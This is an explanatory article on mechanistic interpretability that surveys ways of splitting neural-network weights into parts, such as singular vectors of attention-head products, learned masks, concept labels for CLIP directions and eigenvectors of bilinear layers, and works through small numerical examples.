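# Interpreting neural networks through combinations of their weights

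## Weights, units and the problem of choosing parts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights or parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time until the outputs are good. Looking at the weights one by one doesn't reveal how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer the algorithm the weights carry out. The first step is to divide the network into parts, but it isn't obvious how to divide it. Researchers have mostly looked for parts in the network's architecture, such as single neurons or attention heads, or in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A smaller line of work looks for combinations of weights that each do one job.

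### What a weight matrix does

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. The state of the network at one layer is a list of numbers, the activation vector, and a weight matrix turns one such vector into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers, with one row of the matrix supplying the weights. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

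This matrix sends the input $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ and the input $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$. Because the operation is linear, these two outputs determine the output for every other input.

The simplest kind of matrix is an outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, which has the number $u_iv_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Applying it to an input $x$ gives $u\,(v\cdot x)$. The dot product $v\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along $v$, and the output is $u$ scaled by that amount. This is called a rank-one matrix, and it responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, which is two for $W$.

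Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form that is easier to break into parts. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything earlier layers added.

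Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head passes information through a small number of dimensions, often 64 or 128. A head multiplies the stream at every earlier position by a value matrix, takes a weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Two other matrices, the query and key matrices, produce the vectors whose dot products determine the weights of the average. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

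MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position alone. One matrix maps the stream to a longer vector, typically four times as long, a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and another matrix maps the result back. A neuron is one entry of that longer vector. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With it, and leaving out constant offsets, the whole layer is

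$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_k w^{\text{out}}_k\,\text{ReLU}(w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot x).$$

Each neuron $k$ is therefore close to a rank-one matrix already: it reads one direction and writes one direction, with a gate in between.

To find out what a part does, researchers ablate it. They set its output to zero or to its average value, or shrink it, and check whether the network's output changes. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and researchers usually measure the change in these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For original probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$, it is $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only when the two agree everywhere. Suppose the intact network gives "her" a probability of 0.9 and "his" 0.1, and ablating a part changes both to 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.37 (in natural logarithms), so the part mattered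 for that prediction.

### Why neurons and heads make poor parts

Neurons are a reasonable place to start because the nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts along particular axes, one for each neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, and a privileged basis makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Some neurons do line up with features, such as the curve detectors in image models. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language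 models.

Elhage and colleagues' explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If features are rarely active together, their directions can overlap with little interference.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, in which two neurons store three colours: red as $(1,0)$, green as $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue as $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The amount of red is read off by taking the dot product with the red direction. Pure red gives 1, while pure green and pure blue each give $-\tfrac12$, which a ReLU sets to zero. The readings are less accurate when colours occur together. Red plus green, for example, reads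 as half a unit of each instead of one. Neither neuron stands for a single colour. The first, for instance, is 1 for red and $-\tfrac12$ for both green and blue.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see when such packing arises. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs stored the two most important features on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

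A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that perpendicular features also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. The distinction matters when choosing parts because a better set of axes would recover rotated features, but no set of axes can recover features in superposition, since there are fewer axes than features.

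Attention heads have a similar problem. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traced a feature that is active inside questions starting with "Which", and found that three heads in the same layer each accounted for more than a tenth of its variance. Together, the heads carried information forward from the word "Which". Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer, with 100,000 learned features, each of which could use any mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they tied each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They also found signs that representations spread across layers, since a dictionary of features fitted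 jointly to the heads of two layers needed roughly half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. Jermyn and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the evidence is indirect, but both results count against treating the single head as the natural unit.

However, neurons have regained some support as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons it takes to reproduce one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. They scored every MLP neuron for its influence on the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the output of the MLP layer, after the last matrix, where no axis is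 privileged. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

That is a good argument against dismissing neurons, but a weaker one for treating each neuron as a mechanism, a part of the computation that does one job. A short list of neurons can be enough for verb agreement even if every neuron on the list also does unrelated work on other text. The result also concerns only MLP layers, so it doesn't help with computations that several attention heads share.

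### Learned dictionaries, and the complaint about them

The most popular answer to superposition has been to learn better units from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce an activation vector $x$ by way of a much wider hidden layer:

$$f=g(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, the $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\hat x$ is the attempted copy of $x$. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises having many active entries in $f$. Each entry has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers hope these directions match the network's features. The directions can far outnumber the dimensions of $x$, which is necessary for capturing features in superposition.

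Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder is wide and sparsely active, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and human interpretability.

Both tools have taught researchers a lot about what networks represent, but both leave errors. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a result in which inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries into GPT-4 raised the prediction error to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. The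 nearly random versions came close to the fully trained ones, and sometimes beat them, on KL divergence and prediction error after substitution. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

Researchers who work on weights have a more basic complaint, stated in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that learned dictionaries decompose the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. This is plainly true of sparse autoencoders, which only describe activations. A transcoder does model a computation, but with new weights of its own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this substitute has a different functional form from the original network, which makes it hard to connect the explanation to the parameters and nonlinearities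 that perform the network's computation. They argue that this makes it difficult to edit the parameters with predictable results, or to anticipate how the network will behave on data unlike the data used to study it.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case where a substitute goes wrong in this way. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input number, using two ReLU neurons per number. One input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, makes up 5% of the training data. The transcoder, which stands in for the layer, learned a unit that fires on that input and writes out the whole answer at once, although nothing in the original layer does this. It memorised the example because a memorised answer needs fewer active units.

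Olah presents the note as tentative and describes a remedy that worked in the toy model, which adds a penalty when small changes to the input affect the transcoder's output differently from the layer's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* extends the concern to transcoders whose units write to several later layers. It studied them in a toy model of true-or-false logic where the correct circuit is known. These transcoders could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that matched its behaviour but left out the intermediate steps.

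### One matrix, many exact sums

Splitting the weights themselves avoids this kind of substitution, because pieces that add up to the original matrix reproduce it exactly. Unfortunately, this condition is very easy to meet, so it does little to narrow the choice of pieces.

Take $W$ again. One exact split is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=1.5\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

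This is its singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces whose input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and whose output directions are too. Here one piece responds to the sum of the two inputs and the other to their difference. But it is just as true that

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

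On this account, the matrix sends the sum of the inputs to both outputs and separately copies each input to its own output. This gives three rank-one pieces, although the matrix has rank two. One could also split $W$ into its columns, so that each piece contains all the effects of one input.

There is no end to such splits. Write any split as $W=UV^\top$, with the output directions as the columns of $U$ and the input directions as the columns of $V$. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

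$$W=UV^\top=(UR)(R^{-1}V^\top),$$

and the right-hand side is again an exact sum of the same number of rank-one pieces, generally with different directions.

One might hope that the split needing the fewest pieces would stand out. It depends on the input. Counting the pieces that produce a non-zero output gives:

| Input | Singular value decomposition | Shared piece plus two copies | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
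| $(1,0)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of how to divide the matrix $W$ depends on information that $W$ does not contain, including which inputs the network receives and how later layers use its outputs. Dividing by columns gives the shortest description if most inputs have one active entry, while the singular value decomposition does if the two inputs usually rise and fall together. If the next layer uses only the difference between the two outputs, the piece that writes the same number to both can be removed without any effect, even though it is the largest piece in the singular value decomposition.

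Having more pieces than the matrix's rank is not a safe reason to rule out the three-piece split either. The matrix that turns amounts of red, green and blue into the two-neuron code has rank two, so its singular value decomposition has two pieces, and neither can represent a single colour. Its two singular values are equal, so the choice of perpendicular directions is also arbitrary. Cutting the matrix into columns gives three pieces, one per colour, which is the description a person would want. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns so that their method can find mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

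A whole network can also be described correctly in many ways. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but a poor decomposition, because it is needlessly long and its parts are polysemantic. Choosing a decomposition therefore requires a criterion besides accuracy, such as how simple the parts are, how many of them each input needs, or how well the network runs with the remaining parts removed.

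## Reading directions from the singular vectors of weight matrices

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix exactly and takes little compute, because it uses only the weights. In a transformer, one first has to choose which matrix to split, because an attention head has four weight matrices and each is hard to interpret on its own.

### The two products inside an attention head

Elhage and colleagues showed that the four matrices affect the model only through two products. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, and leave out constant offsets and the rescaling that precedes each layer. The head averages the value vectors $W_Vx_j$ with weights $A_{ij}$ and then applies the output matrix $W_O$. Since each $A_{ij}$ is a single number, it can move past the matrices:

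$$h_i=W_O\sum_jA_{ij}W_Vx_j=\sum_jA_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j.$$

The output-value product $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ determines what an attention head moves from one position to another. In the language model GPT-2 Small, this matrix is 768 × 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head moves passes through a value vector of 64 numbers.

The weights $A_{ij}$ come from scores, each the dot product of a query vector at position $i$ and a key vector at position $j$:

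$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j.$$

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights sum to one. The query-key product $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore determines where the head attends.

Only the products have a fixed meaning. For example, doubling every number in $W_V$ and halving every number in $W_O$ would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the values in $W_V$ alone are partly arbitrary.

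The separation between the two products can also cause errors. For example, a head may attend from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and raise the chances of "mind" and "bay" whenever it does. This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the words the head promotes depend only on the word it attends to. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

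One could study a head by calculating how every possible input token affects every possible output token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the resulting table has 2.5 billion entries per head. Elhage and colleagues were hopeful that the right matrix decomposition could summarise it.

### Turning singular vectors into words

The singular value decomposition writes the output-value product as

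$$W_{OV}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0.$$

Piece $k$ reads along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$. Both directions have length one, so the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the piece. The same decomposition of $W_{QK}$ turns the attention score into a sum:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Here each piece pairs a direction at the current position with a direction at a position the head might attend to, and raises the attention score when both match.

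Each of these directions is a list of 768 numbers. In 2022, Millidge and Black labeled them with tokens using the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in the model, which turns the final residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Every head adds to the same stream, so one can multiply a head's write direction $u_k$ by the unembedding matrix as if $u_k$ were the final residual stream. The few tokens with the highest scores, out of about 50,000, become the direction's label. The same procedure works for the MLP matrices that read from or write to the stream.

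In one late head of GPT-2 Medium, the second direction gave words about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, and the seventh about social media. The first gave only very common words, as it did in many heads. Millidge and Black called roughly 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers highly interpretable, but they had no success with query-key products.

A coherent word list does not by itself show that a singular vector describes a step in the network's computation. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies the same decomposition to a table of word counts and also finds coherent topics, even though no network is involved. Those topics reflect which words occur together.

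*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) labelled the read directions as well as the write directions in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The results depended heavily on depth. Molina found no interpretable pattern in layer 0 and only one interpretable head in layer 5, which had terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last, nine of the twelve heads were interpretable. One paired words about jobs and industries, such as "Dairy" with "USDA" and "trading" with "Sales". Another dealt with gender words, and a third with first and last names.

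Although the decomposition fails in layer 0, most heads there do something simple: when Molina passed common nouns directly through their output-value products, they returned much the same word. The decomposition may fail because a head that copies everything scales many directions by similar amounts, which leaves little basis for preferring some directions over others. The middle layers have a different problem because later layers transform what they write, so a useful direction there need not lie near the direction of any word.

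Molina got mixed results from query-key products. A few pairs in layer 0 were clear, such as one linking "self, class, =, import" to "Python". In the last layer, the query side showed the same themes as the output-value directions (punctuation in one head, gender in another), but the key side showed no clear pattern.

### Learning which directions a task needs

Labeling a direction with words from the vocabulary doesn't show that the model uses it for anything in particular. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) addressed this in *Beyond Components* by decomposing GPT-2 Small and using ablation to learn which singular directions it needs for three standard tasks. The first, indirect object identification, requires the model to continue "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". The second requires a number greater than one given earlier, and the third requires a pronoun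 of the right gender.

They first folded the constant offsets into the weights by adding an extra input that always equals one, so that a single augmented matrix describes each linear step. They did this for the query-key and output-value products of every head and for the two matrices of every MLP layer, and decomposed each result. Every singular direction then received a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. With the model's own weights frozen, they trained the masks to minimise

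$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p\,\|\,p_{\mathcal M}\big]+\lambda\sum_k m_k,$$

where $p$ is the original model's prediction and $p_{\mathcal M}$ is the masked model's. The second term rewards doing without as many directions as possible.

In the output-value and MLP matrices, masking a direction replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer, rather than setting its contribution to zero. This removed the information specific to the original prompt while still giving later layers the kind of inputs they normally receive. In the query-key products, the masks only shrank the directions, because mixing activations from the two prompts would give misleading attention scores.

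| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe this as high fidelity, which fits the pronoun task better than the other two. A divergence of 0.21 is about what results when the probability a model gives one of two options falls from 0.9 to 0.61. The exact-match score of 0.33 on the greater-than task is poor, but that task can have several correct answers, so a masked model could choose a different number and still be correct.

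The experiment does show that the important directions are not simply the largest, since the learned selection had a much lower divergence than a selection by singular value or at random. In head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9), which earlier studies had linked to the indirect object task, the 28th direction responded strongly to names, often more at the first mention than at later ones. In one sentence, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. The seventh direction separated names (about +3.5 on average) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (about −4.4). The first direction responded mainly to the first token of the text.

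Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head carries out several independent computations. But two of the three directions respond to names, so the head might instead do a single job with names, which the decomposition has split between perpendicular axes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally justifies assuming that singular directions match causally relevant subroutines. Their most direct causal evidence comes from the pronoun task, where they found output directions for "he" and "she" and could flip the model's prediction every time by changing how strongly the model wrote along them.

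### Naming directions in an image model

CLIP is a model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained to place matching pictures and captions close together in a shared space. It is convenient to study because researchers can compare a direction inside the image encoder with whole phrases instead of single tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the output-value products in the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder, without using any images. With 16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head, there are 4,096 directions to name.

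Labeling a direction with the nearest few phrases, as the vocabulary method does, often gave incomplete labels. If a direction represents a red apple and the list of concepts has only "red" and "apple", the nearest match misses half of the meaning. Gentile and colleagues instead approximated each write direction by a weighted sum of a few concepts, with no negative weights. Their algorithm starts with the closest concept, subtracts its contribution, and looks for another concept close to the remainder. It scores candidates higher if they resemble the concepts already chosen, so that the final list describes one idea. After each choice, it recalculates all the weights.

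The leading direction of one head came out as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another combined "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which suggests that it represents pairs. None of the methods tested could reconstruct every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts per direction. However, replacing the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions barely changed CLIP's classification accuracy.

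Gentile and colleagues then edited the model by changing singular values. Their best result was on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds don't match the birds' natural habitats. A language model used the labels to pick out the directions related to backgrounds. Setting the singular values of those directions to zero raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy on the worst-classified group of pictures from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy on the worst group to 45.1%. An existing method that removes whole heads raised it to 68.0%, so most of the gain didn't require splitting the heads into directions.

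Other edits had much smaller effects. Rescaling the directions to suit a classification task improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets of flowers, aircraft and textures. Another edit, meant to make CLIP avoid unsafe content, was tested on searches where the correct result was the safe counterpart of an unsafe query. It raised the share of unsafe text queries with the correct result in the top ten from 29.3% to 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for a model trained to avoid unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues also applied their naming method to the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights.

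### The cost of perpendicular directions

Superposition is the hardest case for this whole approach. Return to the code that stores three colours in two neurons, and suppose the next matrix has to produce one reading for each colour:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

For pure green, the input is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the output is $(-\tfrac12,1,-\tfrac12)$. A ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero, leaving only green. Like the matrix that encodes the colours, this matrix has a singular value decomposition with only two pieces. They can be chosen so that one separates red from the other colours and the other separates green from blue.

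Removing the second piece changes the output for green to $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, which is also the output for blue. Removing the first piece instead eliminates the reading of red and weakens those of green and blue by a quarter. Rotating the two directions changes which readings are damaged but doesn't prevent the damage, because every direction in the plane overlaps with at least two of the colours. Cutting $W$ into its three rows works much better. Each row is a rank-one piece that reads one colour, and removing the green row leaves the readings of red and blue intact after the ReLU. The singular value decomposition can't produce this split, because the split has more pieces than the rank of $W$ and its read directions aren't perpendicular.

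The same limit applies to a real head on a larger scale. If it handles 200 features through 64 dimensions, at most 64 singular pieces can describe them. The naming method of Gentile and colleagues can label a direction as a mixture of several concepts, but editing that direction still affects the whole mixture. Ahmad and colleagues list the fixed singular vectors among their method's limitations and suggest letting the directions shift slightly during training. That might help with a direction that is slightly off, but it wouldn't provide more pieces than the rank unless the method also gave up the decomposition.

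Even without superposition, the directions can be unstable when singular values are close together. The matrix with 1.01 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular directions along the two axes. Changing the zeros to 0.02 turns those directions by about 32 degrees but barely changes what the matrix does. In practice, numerical instability makes the results of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a tool that extracts singular vectors, inconsistent across devices, according to its documentation.

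The subspace that a group of such directions spans is much more stable than the individual directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the whole subspaces of different heads and finds representative tokens for each subspace. This avoids an arbitrary choice of axes, but it does not divide the head into smaller parts.

### Inputs and nonlinear functions

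A singular value measures how strongly a matrix amplifies a direction, but not how often or how strongly real inputs point that way. The output of a piece has size $\sigma_k\,|v_k\cdot x|$, so a piece with a singular value of 0.5 can matter a great deal, while one with a singular value of 10 contributes nothing if the inputs never have a component along its $v_k$.

Discarding the small singular values as noise is risky because many learned directions would be lost with them. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with those expected of random matrices, assuming that departures from the random pattern are signs of learning. It found departures among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, and the corresponding directions overlapped considerably with the main directions in which the activations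 vary.

Query-key products are also harder to interpret because the attention scores pass through a softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 13 and 11. A singular piece that adds 10 to every position's score therefore has no effect on where the head attends, even though it can look like the most important piece in the head.

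*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by combining the singular vectors with real prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts from one case in which a head attends strongly from one token to another. It splits the output of every earlier part of the model along the head's singular directions, giving one candidate signal for each part and direction. It estimates how much each candidate contributed to the attention weight after the softmax, then removes the top candidates one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating the procedure on earlier heads traces a circuit back through the model.

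An older version of the method replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. On the indirect object task, the new version reduced the average circuit from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 Small, and from 7,086 to 215 in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction. Many newer models rotate the query and key vectors according to their position in the text, so one fixed $W_{QK}$ no longer gives the right scores. Franco and colleagues solved this by first applying a suitable rotation to the token vectors, which again leaves one matrix per head to decompose.

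They asked a language model to describe each signal from the text where it was strongest, and a judge then checked the description against both strong and random examples. A description passed if it fit the strong examples reliably more often than the random ones, which is a fairly lenient test. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The lower share in the largest model is discouraging, although three models with different designs can't establish a trend.

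The circuits give better support for looking inside heads. When Franco and colleagues ran the indirect object task in four languages, the model reused many of the same heads, but the signals those heads received often differed by language, which a head-level diagram would not have shown. However, ACC++ still depends on perpendicular directions taken from one matrix at a time, whereas some later methods learn how to split the query and key matrices.

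This approach is harder to apply to MLP layers. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes using the singular directions of MLP matrices as a training-free replacement for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The SVD splits each matrix into pieces that sum exactly to it, but the effects of those pieces don't add up across the layer. Suppose one piece of the input matrix contributes $+1$ to a neuron and another contributes $-1$. The ReLU then outputs 0, although it would output 1 if only the first piece were present. A piece's effect on the layer's output therefore depends on which other pieces are active.

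Elhage and colleagues could avoid the corresponding difficulty in attention by recording the attention weights on one run and holding them fixed on a second, which makes each head a linear function of its input. They found no equivalent method for MLP layers. Ahmad and colleagues do not need to calculate the interaction, because they run the complete masked model and measure its output. This shows which directions a task depends on, but not how those directions combine inside the layer.

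## Bilinear layers, whose nonlinearity can be read from the weights

An ordinary MLP layer is hard to analyse from its weights because the input determines which of them affect the output. When the ReLU sets a neuron to zero, that neuron's weights have no effect. For any one input, the layer therefore acts like a single matrix, the sum of $w^{\text{out}}_k(w^{\text{in}}_k)^\top$ over the active neurons. An input that activates different neurons gives a different matrix. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 such matrices, and each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. *TensorLens* (2026) describes a whole transformer as one linear operator, but that operator also depends on the input.

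One way around this is to build networks from layers that have no switches. Many language models, including Llama and Mistral, already use gated linear units, MLP layers that multiply two linear maps of the input together:

$$\text{GLU}(x)=P\big((Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx)\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries of two vectors, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $P$ maps the result back to the residual stream. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$:

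$$\text{Bilinear}(x)=P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big).$$

The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but the same formula holds for every input. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using such layers because linear algebra can describe them completely. It also showed how to add them to the framework of Elhage and colleagues, which had covered only transformers without MLP layers.

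### Interaction matrices and their eigenvectors

Hidden unit $a$ of a bilinear layer multiplies two dot products, one with row $a$ of $W$ and one with row $a$ of $V$:

$$(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^\top(w_av_a^\top)\,x=\sum_{i,j}w_{ai}v_{aj}\,x_ix_j.$$

To explain the output along some direction $u$, such as the one that scores an image as a 3, add up the hidden units, weighting each by the amount $c_a$ that it writes along $u$. The result is a weighted sum of products $x_ix_j$. Since $x_ix_j$ equals $x_jx_i$, only the total of their two weights matters, and one can replace both weights with their average. This gives a symmetric interaction matrix:

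$$u\cdot\text{Bilinear}(x)=x^\top Qx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_ac_a\,(w_av_a^\top+v_aw_a^\top).$$

A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it stretches or flips without turning. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ gives the amount of stretching, with a minus sign for a flip. With eigenvectors $e_k$ of length one, the output becomes

$$x^\top Qx=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(e_k\cdot x)^2.$$

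Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. A match with the pattern raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. The output is exactly the sum of these effects, with no terms that mix two patterns.

Take a layer with two inputs, one output and one hidden unit, with $w=(2,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$. It computes $2x_1x_2$. Averaging the two off-diagonal weights gives

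$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvector is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1, and the other is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −1. Their contributions are:

| Input | From $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | From $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 0 | −2 | −2 |
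| $(-1,-1)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For inputs of 0 or 1, this is an AND gate. Each input alone has no effect because the two patterns cancel. Squaring also makes an input and its negative always give the same output, as the last row shows.

The interaction matrices also remove some of the arbitrariness in the weights. Swapping $W$ and $V$ changes the weights but leaves every $Q$ unchanged. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric interaction matrices agree, so $Q$ is determined by the function. Dividing $Q$ into perpendicular eigenvectors is still a choice, as it was with singular vectors.

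Bilinear layers cope better with superposition, though. Suppose a layer receives the two-neuron colour code and has three outputs, each the square of one colour's reading. Each output has its own interaction matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector is that colour's direction. The method recovers all three directions even though they overlap and there are only two dimensions, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular only within one output. But if one studies the sum of the three outputs instead, the interaction matrix is

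$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

for which every direction is an eigenvector, and no trace of the colours remains. The method depends heavily on choosing good output directions.

### Image classifiers

This choice is easy for image classifiers, which have one output direction per class. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) trained small networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and drew each eigenvector as an image. Many looked like a whole digit or a characteristic stroke. Keeping only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

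*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), written with Oramas and Sharkey, extended this work. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. One negative eigenvector responded to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The leading eigenvectors of networks trained from different random starting points had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical directions), so these eigenvectors aren't specific to one training run.

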